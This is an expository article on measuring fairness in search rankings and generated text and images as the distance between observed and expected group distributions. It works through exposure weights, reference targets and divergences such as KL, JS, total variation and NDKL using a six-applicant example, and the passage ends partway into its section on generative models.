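# Measuring fairness as distance from an expected distribution in ranked and generated outputs

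## What is compared, and how the distance is measured

Many fairness measures for search engines, recommender systems and generative AI models compare the distribution a system produced with the distribution somebody expected. The produced distribution might be how attention to a list of job applicants divides between women and men, or what fraction of a thousand generated pictures of a doctor show a woman. The measure expresses the difference between the two distributions as a single number, which is zero when they match. Researchers use these numbers to audit and compare systems and to train new ones.

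*Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) divides a group-based ranking score into three computations: measuring each group's representation in the ranking, setting a target for it, and comparing the two. Scores for generated text and images depend on the same choices. To interpret an unfairness score of 0.15, readers therefore need to know what the evaluators counted, what they compared it with, and which formula they used to measure the difference. Changing any of these changes the same system's score, sometimes enough to reverse the verdict on its fairness.

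### One output and many

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example in which a job site ranks six applicants for a software post, three men (group A) and three women (group B). Each applicant's relevance is the proportion of employers who would find that person suitable. The values are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 in group A, and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 in group B. Sorting by relevance, the traditional rule for search engines, gives the order A A A B B B.

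The groups' average scores in that list differ by only 0.03, yet one group has the whole top half of the page. No single placement looks unfair, because each applicant scores higher than the next one down. But if the site shows this order to every employer who searches, the same three people are in the bottom half every time because of an average difference of three employers in a hundred.

The point is clearer for generated people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates instance harms, which a single output can cause (such as a slur), from distributional harms, which appear only in the aggregate. For example, the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model may be harmful if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when nothing in the context calls for it. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Should Be Generated?* that an invented character has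 no true gender or religion for the model to get wrong, so no single output is an error and only the pattern over many outputs can be assessed.

### Groups, attention and exposure

A group is a set of people or items that share an attribute, such as gender, race or country. Combining attributes gives intersectional groups, such as older women from one region. For generated pictures, the evaluator can count how many show a member of each group. Counting is not enough for rankings, because the person in first place gets more attention than the person in sixth.

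Evaluators therefore give each rank an attention weight, a number that usually falls as one goes down the list. An item's exposure is the weight of the rank it holds, and a group's exposure is the sum over its members. Singh and Joachims use a standard logarithmic weight, 1/log₂(rank + 1). For six ranks this gives 1, 0.631, 0.500, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356, or 3.305 in all. Group A holds the first three, which add up to 2.131, so its share of exposure is 64.5%. Group B has the remaining 35.5%. These two shares are the observed distribution. (Singh and Joachims describe the women as getting 30% less exposure, which fits the 29-point difference between the shares. In relative terms group B gets 45% less than group A, so it pays to check which kind of percentage a fairness figure is.)

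Reordering the list can't fully fix this, because no single order of these six people splits exposure evenly. First place has a weight of 1, so even if the other two members of the top person's group take the bottom two ranks, the group still gets 52.7% of the exposure. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) make the general argument for individual items that a fixed ranking always gives some relevant items more exposure than others that are just as relevant. They propose measuring expected exposure instead, which is the weight of each rank times the probability that the system puts the item there, summed over all ranks. A site that tosses a coin between A A A B B B and B B B A A A gives each group exactly half of the expected exposure. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) add up the attention each person has received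 over a series of rankings and reorder later lists to make up for earlier shortfalls. Neither remedy is much use for a shortlist that an employer draws up only once.

These measurements depend on the weights, which model how people look at a page. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a rank as the fraction of users who examine the item there, which researchers can measure with eye-tracking or estimate by swapping items between ranks. Many scores instead assume a curve. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, list logarithmic curves, geometric curves (a fixed proportion of users stop reading at each item) and cascade models, in which users are more likely to stop after seeing something relevant. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, note that even the base of the logarithm is an empirical choice. Changing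 the base doesn't affect the shares, because it multiplies every weight by the same constant, but changing the shape of the curve can change them.

Decent evidence suggests that how attention varies with position depends on the interface. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) analysed the gaze of 87 people choosing films on a mock streaming page, which had ten rows of fifteen films that users could page through sideways. The familiar web-search pattern, in which attention fades both downwards and to the right, held vertically but not horizontally. A film's chance of being clicked once someone had looked at it also varied by position, although most click models assume it is constant. Position weights borrowed from web search would therefore misstate exposure on such a page.

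*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI-written summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. The data are observational, so the summary may not be the cause. A uniform drop would not change any group's share of attention, so the finding matters for these scores only if some ranks lose more attention than others.

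Generated outputs need no attention weights, but it can be unclear which category to count them in. Zheng and colleagues count one main character per text and assign a category only when the text gives explicit evidence for it. They exclude texts without such evidence from the shares, so two models can get the same score even if one leaves religion, for example, unstated far more often. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the rate of usable outputs separately.

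### References and targets

An observed share of 64.5% can be judged fair or unfair only by comparing it with another distribution, called a reference distribution. A reference distribution becomes a target when somebody adopts it as the standard the system ought to meet. Zheng and colleagues insist on this distinction. In their view, a census table describes a population, but concluding that a model's output should match it takes a further argument. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) accepts that every target is a normative choice and asks developers to declare theirs openly so that others can inspect it and object.

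Kırnap and colleagues describe three common expected distributions for rankings: equal shares for all groups, shares that match each group's presence in the collection, and shares that match its relevance to the query. Relevance here stands in for merit, meaning whatever is supposed to justify more exposure. For the six applicants, the first two both give 50/50, and relevance gives 51/49 because group A has 2.37 of the 4.65 points of relevance. The list over-exposes group A under all three, by 13.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

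Suppose instead that four in five people in the profession belong to group A, and that the evaluator uses 80/20 as the reference. The same list, with the same weights, now under-exposes group A by 15.5 points, so changing the reference alone reverses the verdict.

The weights can do the same thing. This table gives group A's surplus or shortfall, in percentage points, for the one list A A A B B B:

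| Attention weights | Group A's share | Against 50/50 | Against 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all ranks (a head count) | 50.0% | 0 | −30.0 |
| Geometric, 85% of users go on to the next item | 62.0% | +12.0 | −18.0 |
| 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 64.5% | +14.5 | −15.5 |
| 1/log₂(rank), with ranks 1 and 2 both at 1 | 66.6% | +16.6 | −13.4 |
| Geometric, 50% of users go on to the next item | 88.9% | +38.9 | +8.9 |

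The three middle rows roughly agree. But an evaluator who assumes that half the remaining readers stop at each item will find group A over-exposed even against an expected 80/20 split.

The choice of reference can greatly change the measured distance. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual chief executives there and 49.8% of residents, so the model at 77% overrepresents women by 44 points relative to chief executives and about 27 relative to residents. In their larger test, on race, religion and sexual orientation, the models' average distance from the make-up of the resident population ranged from 0.508 to 0.606 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing that reference with equal shares for every category changed the individual scores for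 the same generated texts by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, more than half the size of the scores themselves.

Deciding whether a system passes requires a tolerance as well as a target. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) sort studies of image generators into those that only describe a skew, those that measure the distance to a declared ideal, and those that also say how much distance is acceptable. They found few of the last kind. Against a 50/50 target, the six-applicant list would fail with a tolerance of 10 points but pass with one of 20. Zheng and colleagues caution that reading a distance as a degree of unfairness assumes that unfairness in this setting is the same as distance from the right target. It also assumes that the chosen target is close enough to the right one, and that the finite sample is close enough to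 the distribution it came from.

### Five formulas for the gap

Here pᵢ is the observed share of group i, and rᵢ is its reference share. *What's in a Query* (2025) defines a divergence for fair ranking as a function that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A metric, or distance in the strict sense, must also be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Several popular measures don't meet one or both of these extra conditions.

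**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|

Total variation distance is the share of exposure that would have to move from one group to another to close the gap. For the six applicants, compared with a 50/50 split, it is 0.145. Some researchers, including Biega and colleagues and Kırnap and colleagues, leave out the factor of one half, which would give 0.29 for the same list.

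**Squared distance**, the square of the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance, is

L2² = Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)²

and comes to 0.042. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. Take four groups that should have 25% each. If one group loses 20 points to another, the squared distance is 0.08; if two groups lose 10 points each to the other two, it is 0.04. Total variation is 0.20 in both cases. Which behaviour is better depends on whether one minds more about the total shortfall or about its falling on a single group.

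**KL divergence** (Kullback-Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between observed and reference shares:

KL(p‖r) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The example gives 0.061 bits, or 0.043 with natural logarithms. Because KL uses ratios, the same gap counts more when the expected share is small. Changing the reference from 50/50 to 80/20 barely changes total variation but raises KL by half, since group B now has nearly twice its expected 20%. KL also depends on the order of the two distributions, and papers differ on which comes first. Raj and Ekstrand put the observed distribution first, as above. Kırnap and colleagues put the target first, which gives 0.063 bits with the 50/50 reference. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) uses KL as a training objective to move a ranking system towards a desired distribution of exposure.

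**JS divergence** (Jensen-Shannon) compares each distribution with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + rᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(r‖m)

With base-2 logarithms, JS divergence lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is only 0.016, although the list is 14.5 points off. For modest gaps, JS grows roughly with the square of the gap, so small values make the gap look smaller than it is. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) points out that JS is not a metric but its square root is. In the example the square root is 0.125, which is much closer to the size of the actual gap.

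**Wasserstein distance**, also known as earth mover's distance, measures how much share has to move and how far. For ordered categories, with Pᵢ and Rᵢ as running totals of the shares up to category i, the version in Sakai (2022), in *On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence*, is

W = Σ |Pᵢ − Rᵢ| / (number of categories − 1)

With only two groups it equals total variation.

| Divergence | Against 50/50 | Against 80/20 | Upper limit | Order of categories |
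|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.145 | 0.155 | 1 | No effect |
| Squared distance | 0.042 | 0.048 | 2 | No effect |
| KL, observed first | 0.061 bits | 0.094 bits | None | No effect |
| JS, base 2 | 0.016 bits | 0.022 bits | 1 | No effect |
| Wasserstein, normalised | 0.145 | 0.155 | 1 | Counts |

Empty categories can make KL infinite. Under the usual convention, which Gibbs and Su (2002) set out in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, a group with no observed share adds nothing to KL(p‖r), but a group with some observed share and a reference share of zero makes the sum infinite. Suppose the job site shows only its top three, so group B has no exposure. Against 50/50, KL is exactly 1 bit with the observed distribution first and infinite with the reference first. JS is 0.311 in either order, and total variation is 0.5. Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022), in *A Versatile Framework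 for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness*, note that zeros in the target are quite likely once evaluators combine attributes, for instance men over ninety. They prefer JS to KL for this reason and because KL has no upper limit. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of generated faces, reports KL but adds JS and total variation as bounded measures. The symmetry of JS is a weaker argument for it because, as Sakai says, evaluators know which distribution is the standard and don't need a formula that treats both alike.

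Order matters for attributes such as age or income. Sakai and colleagues imagine scholarship applicants in four income bands, with a target of 75% for the lowest band and 25% for the next. Suppose two systems both give 75% to the lowest band, but one gives the remaining 25% to the third band and the other gives it to the richest. Total variation and JS are both 0.25 for each system, and KL is infinite for each. Wasserstein distance is 0.083 for the first system and 0.167 for the second, which matches the intuition that the second is further from the target. To use it, somebody must decide how far apart the categories are. This is fairly easy for age bands, and *DebiasPI* (2025) uses earth mover's distance alongside JS to compare desired and generated attributes of people in images. Race has no sensible ordering, and if every category is equally far from every other, Wasserstein distance reduces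 to total variation.

None of the five formulas distinguishes over-representation from under-representation. Reversing the list to B B B A A A leaves every figure against 50/50 unchanged, although group B now has the advantage. An evaluator concerned with one disadvantaged group has to look at each group's signed gap, because the gaps sum to zero across all groups. The individual terms of the KL sum are also signed. In the original order, group A contributes +0.237 bits and group B −0.175. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* breaks KL down in this way to find which demographic categories account for the shift when a prompt asks for a happy or an angry face.

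## Scores for ranked lists

Scores for rankings differ mainly in when they compare a ranking with the reference distribution. Some compare the groups' shares with it at several depths of one list and average the gaps. Others first add up each group's exposure, either in a single list or in everything a system shows over many searches, and make the comparison once. This is partly why the six-applicant list A A A B B B can score 0.67 on one measure and 0.016 on another.

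### Prefix scores

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, reasoned that a fair mix of groups matters more near the top of a list, because a higher place is worth more to whoever holds it. They compared a protected group's share of several prefixes (the top 10, the top 20 and so on) with its share of the whole list. A protected group is one that the evaluator wants to guard against discrimination, such as women or a racial minority. Their normalized discounted difference, or rND, is

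rND = (1/Z) Σ |s(k) − s(n)| / log₂ k, for k = 10, 20, 30, …, n

Here s(k) is the protected group's share of the first k places, and s(n) is its share of all n. The logarithm makes a gap in the top 10 count exactly twice as much as the same gap in the top 100. Z is the highest total that any list with the same length and group sizes could reach, so the score runs from 0, when the group's share of every prefix matches its share of the whole list, to 1 for the worst possible order. Because the reference distribution comes from the list itself, rND doesn't account for people whom the ranker left off the list.

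A second version, rKL, replaces the absolute difference with the KL divergence between the prefix and the whole list. Yang and Stoyanovich added it partly because many training methods need smooth functions, and rND is not differentiable where the difference is zero. Their other reason was that KL divergence works for any number of groups, whereas rND handles only two.

Yang and Stoyanovich's third score, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other members instead of the protected group's share, and it works less well. The ratio is undefined when a prefix contains only protected members. They set it to 0 in that case, so such a prefix gets the same value as one with no protected members. They conclude that rRD is suitable only when the protected group makes up at most half of the list and is at a disadvantage in it.

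They tried the scores on records of close to 7,000 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had analysed. Ordering the defendants by predicted risk of reoffending, with Black defendants as the protected group, gave an rND of 0.44 and an rKL of 0.17. Ordering them by number of earlier arrests gave 0.23 and 0.04. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but here rKL is close to the square of rND, because KL grows roughly with the square of a modest gap. A reader who saw only the 0.04 might think that little was wrong. (A high place on these lists is bad for the person who holds it. The scores don't reflect that, since rND and rKL treat a surplus and a shortfall alike.)

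LinkedIn, the professional networking site, needed scores for the candidate searches that recruiters run on it. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, began with a measure they call skew:

Skew@k = ln (group's share of the top k / group's desired share)

A group with half its desired share has a skew of −0.69, and one with double its desired share has +0.69. (In their worked example men should be 40% of the results and are 20 of the top 100. The printed skew is −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm of a half.) Skew is easy to explain, but each group needs its own figure, and the figure depends on k. To deal with the first problem they report the lowest and highest skew of any group, as MinSkew and MaxSkew. For the second they propose normalized discounted cumulative KL divergence, or NDKL:

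NDKL = (1/Z) Σ KL(top k ‖ desired) / log₂(k + 1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …, n

The KL term at each prefix is the average of the groups' skews, weighted by their observed shares. The desired distribution can come from a source outside the list, such as a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) use and compare both rKL and NDKL in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*. NDKL includes every prefix, while rKL uses chosen cut-offs. In NDKL, Z is just the sum of the weights, so the score has no fixed maximum of 1.

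Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL is harder to interpret than skew and, like KL divergence itself, doesn't show which group is underrepresented.

### Calculating NDKL for six applicants

This table shows the NDKL calculation for the list A A A B B B and for the same six people in alternating order, with a 50/50 target and base-2 logarithms.

| Prefix | Weight, 1/log₂(k + 1) | A A A B B B: share of A | KL | Weight × KL | A B A B A B: share of A | KL | Weight × KL |
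|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Top 2 | 0.631 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.631 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 0.500 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 67% | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| Top 4 | 0.431 | 75% | 0.189 | 0.081 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Top 5 | 0.387 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.011 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| All 6 | 0.356 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.305 | | | 2.223 | | | 1.052 |

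Dividing each total by 3.305 gives 0.673 bits for A A A B B B and 0.318 bits for the alternating order. With natural logarithms, which Geyik and colleagues use, the figures are 0.466 and 0.221.

No order of these six people can score below 0.318. The first prefix holds one person, so its distribution is always 100/0 and its divergence from 50/50 is always 1 bit. This term contributes 0.303 to the score. The top three and the top five can't divide evenly either. Because the first prefix always holds one person, no list whose target includes more than one group can score zero. The minimum score falls as lists get longer. It is about 0.05 bits for 100 people, 50 from each group, in perfect alternation.

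The JS divergence between the exposure shares of A A A B B B and 50/50 is only 0.016, over forty times smaller than the list's NDKL of 0.67. Some of this difference comes from the formula, since the KL divergence of the same shares is 0.061 bits. NDKL also weights the top of the list much more heavily than its logarithmic discount alone would, because the first person belongs to all six prefixes. If each prefix's weight is divided equally among its members, first place gets 52% of the total weight, compared with 30% of the exposure. Those weights would give group A an 87% share and a KL divergence of 0.43. The remaining increase to 0.67 comes from computing the divergence at each prefix before averaging. KL grows faster than a prefix's distance from 50/50, so the three prefixes that contain only group A dominate the average.

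The two scores can even disagree about which order is fairer:

| Order | Group A's share of exposure | Exposure JS, bits | NDKL, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A B B B | 64.5% | 0.016 | 0.673 |
| A B A B A B | 57.1% | 0.004 | 0.318 |
| A B B A B A | 54.1% | 0.001 | 0.318 |
| A B B B A A | 52.7% | 0.0005 | 0.343 |

The last order splits exposure most evenly, but it has a worse NDKL score than both alternating orders because three of its top four are from group B. The second and third orders have the same NDKL score, although group A gets three points more exposure in the second.

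A raw NDKL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest and highest values possible for that list, which are 0.318 and 0.673 here. Rescaling helps but adds another convention. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of rKL that can use every rank as a cut-off and divides by the worst total any order could reach. On that scale, A A A B B B gets exactly 1 and the alternating order gets 0.47. The worst order's NDKL in natural logarithms also rounds to 0.47, so 0.47 could describe the best order or the worst, depending on the convention. Schumacher and colleagues also varied list length from 20 to 500 people and found that none of the scores they plotted kept a constant range.

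Geyik and colleagues also define a measure without this floor, InfeasibleIndex. It counts the prefixes in which some group has fewer members than its target share, rounded down to a whole number. In the top one, each group's share is half a place, which rounds down to zero, so either group may come first. A A A B B B scores 3 because it has too few Bs in the top two, three and four, while the alternating orders score 0.

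### Exposure ratios, with and without merit

Singh and Joachims measure exposure directly instead of using prefixes. Because they allow the ranking to be random, they use expected exposure, which for person i is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i is placed at rank j and vⱼ is that rank's attention weight. For a group, they average exposure over its members, so a larger group doesn't look favoured merely because it has more people.

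Their simplest rule, demographic parity of exposure, requires both groups to have the same average exposure. In A A A B B B the averages are 0.710 and 0.391, a ratio of 1.82. To remove the gap, Singh and Joachims use a linear program to find the probabilities Pᵢⱼ that make the ranking as useful to employers as the rule allows. A standard decomposition then turns those probabilities into a lottery over ordinary lists, and each employer sees one list drawn from it. For the six applicants, a lottery over two lists is enough. It lowers discounted cumulative gain (DCG) by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. DCG is a common measure of ranking quality that adds up relevance, with less weight further down the list.

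The cost is small because the six people are about equally suitable. Singh and Joachims then lower the women's relevance to between 0.01 and 0.03. The rule takes no account of relevance, so it yields the same lottery, and roughly every second person near the top is now unsuitable. This is their reason for a second rule, merit-proportional exposure, under which each group's average exposure must be proportional to its average relevance. They measure departures from it with

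DTR = (exposure of A / relevance of A) ÷ (exposure of B / relevance of B)

A disparate treatment ratio (DTR) of 1 is fair. For A A A B B B, the DTR is about 1.75, a little below the plain ratio of 1.82, because group A's slightly higher relevance justifies a little of its extra exposure. A third ratio, the disparate impact ratio (DIR), replaces exposure with expected clicks, which Singh and Joachims model as exposure times relevance. The DIR for this ranking is 1.82, the same as the plain ratio.

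Ratios show which group is ahead, but they fail in extreme cases. If the site shows only its top three, group B has no exposure and every ratio is infinite. DTR also can't be computed if a group has no relevant members. Raj and Ekstrand take logarithms so that a twofold advantage for either group is the same distance from zero. They also rename DTR and DIR the exposed utility ratio (EUR) and realized utility ratio (RUR), because they consider exposure an impact on people's prospects, not a treatment.

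Equal averages can hide large differences within a group. Singh and Joachims note that even in their merit-proportional solution, exposure drops as steeply from one man to the next as it did between the groups before that solution was applied.

### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, object to the fixed logarithmic weights in earlier scores. They note that in a list of 100 results, these weights give the last eight places more total attention than the first place. They cite an estimate that the first Google result receives about 30% of all clicks. They also argue that a single curve can't describe the attention of both someone looking for a film trailer and a recruiter reading dozens of résumés.

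The researchers compare each group's share of exposure with an estimate of its share of the population. Group membership can be a probability, so the calculation can include a candidate whom a name-based classifier rates as 70% likely to be a woman. They usually estimate the population from the results themselves, because there are no census figures for groups such as Android developers in a small Alabama town. This estimate leaves out anyone the site never listed, so they recommend testing for such exclusion first. An earlier audit of résumé sites tested for it by posting pairs of résumés that differed only in gender.

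Sapiezynski and colleagues meant this as a test rather than a single score. They asked whether any plausible attention curve would make a list fair and, if so, whether real users behave that way. They ran the test on 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé search engine, using a lenient threshold of one standard error. About 92% of the lists passed under at least one curve, and the failures disadvantaged women somewhat more often than men. At two standard errors every list passed, so the exercise illustrates the method but is weak evidence of bias. Their web-search example is more informative, because the results for "medicare reform" leaned towards one political side or the other depending on how steeply attention fell, although their order never changed.

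Raj and Ekstrand turned the test into a score and named it attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF. It is the divergence between a list's exposure shares and the reference distribution, with the curve and the formula left to the evaluator:

AWRF = D(exposure shares, reference shares)

The 0.016 for A A A B B B is an AWRF score computed with logarithmic weights and JS divergence. Schumacher and colleagues report that TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, used JS in its 2022 fair-ranking task. In their own analysis, they subtract the divergence from 1 so that higher means fairer. A A A B B B then scores 0.984 out of 1, even though no other order of those six people divides exposure more unevenly.

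### Adding up attention over many rankings

Biega and colleagues apply their standard to a whole series of rankings, since one list can rarely meet it. Each person's accumulated attention should be proportional to that person's accumulated relevance:

unfairness = Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

Aᵢ is the total attention person i has received over all the rankings, and Rᵢ is their total relevance over the same rankings. Within each ranking, attention and relevance are each scaled to sum to 1 across people. Raj and Ekstrand call this score inequity of amortized attention, or IAA.

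Suppose six employers search and all see the ranking A A A B B B. The top applicant gets 30.3% of the attention but has 17.2% of the relevance, and the last gets 10.8% of the attention but has 16.1% of the relevance. Taking the absolute gap between each person's total attention and total relevance over the six searches, then adding the gaps for all six people, gives 1.82. If the site rotates the order so that everyone holds each rank once, the sum falls to 0.12. It doesn't reach zero because the applicants differ slightly in relevance, which equal rotation does not account for.

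Biega and colleagues' program reorders each list to shrink the gaps accumulated so far, instead of rotating, subject to a floor on ranking quality. With the floor at 100%, it can swap only people with tied relevance, and with no floor it can use any order. Biega and colleagues suggest treating everyone as equally relevant when there is reason to distrust the relevance scores, or when a list answers no query, such as a list of candidates on an election information site. Otherwise their standard uses the system's own predictions of relevance, so a system that underrates women can give them less attention and still score zero for unfairness.

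Luck also matters less over a long series of searches. *What's in a Query* assumes that searches are independent and that each one either brings a person attention or does not. If the person's expected total is E, the probability of missing it by a fraction δ or more is then at most 2·exp(−δ²E/(2 + δ)). Someone who expects to get attention 100 times has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a total that is off by half or more. For someone who expects it 10 times, the bound is 0.74, which is too high to guarantee much. Sapiezynski and colleagues saw a related effect in 672 lists from a dating site that reshuffled its results. Individual lists often favoured one racial group or another, but the more lists they pooled, the more often the pool passed their test.

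But pooling assumes that a surplus today can compensate for a shortfall last week. That assumption is more reasonable for a driver who takes fares all year than for an applicant for one job. The total also doesn't show who is behind, and Biega and colleagues acknowledge that it is the same whether many people each miss out slightly or a few miss out badly.

### Expected exposure

A randomized system offers another way to spread attention, and Diaz and colleagues judge such a system by comparing it with an ideal one. Their principle is that items of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure. The ideal policy always puts more relevant items above less relevant ones, and it shuffles ties with equal probability. The exposure each item would receive under that policy is its target, ε*, and the score is the squared distance between this and what the system delivers, ε:

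loss = ‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖²

The first term, expected exposure disparity, grows as a few items take more of the exposure. The second measures how much exposure goes to relevant items, and the third is constant for a given query. Separating these terms is useful because a system can lower disparity by shuffling all items, including irrelevant ones, which makes the search results poor. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) calls the result of such a shuffle "random exposure" and distinguishes it from "target exposure".

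If the evaluator labels all six applicants simply "relevant", each should get a sixth of the total exposure, or 0.551. A fixed list A A A B B B then has a loss of 0.29. Choosing between A A A B B B and B B B A A A by coin toss gives the two groups equal exposure but still leaves a loss of 0.09, since the person in the middle of each group never comes first. Shuffling all six applicants at random brings the loss to zero.

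But if the evaluator takes the relevance values literally, from 0.80 down to 0.75, there are no ties, and the ideal policy has only one possible order, A A A B B B. The list that gave one group the whole top half of the page then has a loss of zero. The loss therefore depends on how coarsely relevance is graded. Expected exposure removes arbitrary differences between tied items, but it doesn't by itself address Singh and Joachims's complaint that tiny differences in merit lead to large differences in attention.

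The 2020 TREC task used this approach and asked for many rankings per query. According to *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), the organisers measured the exposure of documents' authors with a model in which a reader works down the list and may stop after each item:

exposure at rank i = γ^(i−1) × Π (1 − probability of stopping at item j), over all items j above rank i

Here γ is the probability of continuing regardless of what the reader has found. Under this model, an author's exposure depends on the papers ranked above theirs as well as on their own paper's rank, because some readers stop after a very good first paper and never reach the second.

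### Comparing whole distributions

Two people can receive the same total attention from very different searches. *What's in a Query* describes a hypothetical site that ranks equally good doctors for four searches, some of them for bad qualities such as "rude". A female doctor gets attention only in the searches for bad qualities. Her total attention matches her relevance, so the rankings count as fair under a score based on totals.

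The method in that paper, DistFaiR, changes the amortized score in two ways. It compares the distribution of a person's attention over the searches with the distribution of that person's relevance, and it reports the largest gap that any individual has instead of the sum:

unfairness = maxᵢ D(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

The paper tries three choices of D. The first is the plain difference in means. The second adds the difference in standard deviations. The third is a Wasserstein distance, which sorts a person's attention values and relevance values separately, from lowest to highest, and averages the differences between the matched pairs. (Sorting discards which search each value came from. A dentist who appears for "optometrist" and never for "dentist" could still have a distance of zero.)

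The paper proves that for suitable divergences the worst group gap can't exceed the worst individual gap. When gaps are measured with means, a group's gap is the average of its members' signed gaps, so it can't be further from zero than the member gap that is furthest from zero.

In the experiments, programs reordered the top 50 results of each search to reduce unfairness. The clearest differences came from data on 6,197 doctors from the review site RateMDs, with 60 searches such as "short wait time". This table shows the change in unfairness from the original rankings, so negative figures are improvements. All gaps are measured by means. The last column gives the share of the original ranking quality that remained.

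| Method | Worst individual gap | Worst group gap | Sum of individual gaps | Quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized attention (Biega and colleagues) | −28.3% | +7.9% | −5.7% | 89% |
| Fairness of exposure (Singh and Joachims) | −3.4% | −27.0% | +0.3% | 97% |
| DistFaiR, means | −69.8% | −62.2% | +0.4% | 85% |
| DistFaiR, means and standard deviations | −66.8% | −40.0% | +0.6% | 84% |
| DistFaiR, Wasserstein | −67.8% | −57.4% | +1.7% | 84% |

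DistFaiR helped the worst-off doctor far more than the earlier methods did, but with some loss of quality and no improvement in the total. The amortized method did best on the sum of gaps and DistFaiR on the worst individual gap, but each was built to reduce that quantity, so the table doesn't show which is fairer. Fairness of exposure kept the most quality but led on none of the three gaps. DistFaiR's advantage also didn't hold on other datasets. On 13,500 Wikipedia articles from a TREC test, the means version of DistFaiR and the amortized method both cut the worst individual gap by 68.8%, and on two synthetic datasets they were within a percentage point of each other. On one of the synthetic datasets, all three versions of DistFaiR increased the worst group gap, by 36% to 125%, while the amortized method reduced it by 39%. The theorem allows this because it only limits how large the group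 gap can be.

The results give little support to the idea that whole distributions matter more than averages. On the RateMDs data, the version that uses only means reduced the gap in means and standard deviations by 86.74%, compared with 86.75% for the version designed to reduce that gap. Most of the improvement over the amortized method seems to have come from focusing on the worst-off person instead of the sum.

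None of the three distances reliably detects the female doctor's problem, since they don't use the meaning of a search. *What's in a Query* therefore multiplies attention and relevance by a number for each search, which is positive when a high place is welcome and negative when it is not. Leaving out this number can make rankings look fairer than they are, which the paper calls fairwashing. The size and direction of the correction depend on which distance is used. In a test with candidate lists from the career site Xing, the paper treated all candidates as equally relevant and assumed that recruiters cared about only four software-related searches. Measured unfairness between men and women rose by 16% when the distance compared only means and by 40% when it compared means and standard deviations, but fell by 90% with the Wasserstein distance.

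## Scores for generated text and images

A job site ranks real people, each with a gender and some measure of suitability. When a language model writes a story about a nurse, it invents the nurse instead of choosing one from a pool of candidates. Merit-proportional exposure doesn't apply here, because nobody is passed over and the invented nurse has no relevance that could justify more or less exposure. Zheng and colleagues examined thirteen standard definitions of fairness in machine learning, such as equal error rates across groups, and found that none of them supplies a target for invented people. The definitions constrain decisions about real individuals, and many also need a true outcome to check each decision against.

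The evaluator also has to infer each person's group from the output and run the same prompt many times. The results for each prompt have to be compared with the expected distribution separately before any averaging. Otherwise, a model that makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman would look balanced when the doctor and nurse outputs were pooled.

### From prompts to shares

Most scores come from the same sequence of steps: write a set of prompts, sample each one repeatedly, label the outputs, turn the labels into shares, and compute a divergence. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, describe an early version for image generators. A classifier labels each picture, the average of its labels estimates the generator's shares, and the evaluator compares these with equal shares. (Even a very accurate classifier can distort the estimate.)

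Text involves more choices. Zheng and colleagues combined twelve places, six jobs, two formats (a story or a character sketch) and two ways of asking, and sampled each combination 30 times. This produced 8,640 outputs per model and 51,840 across the six models.

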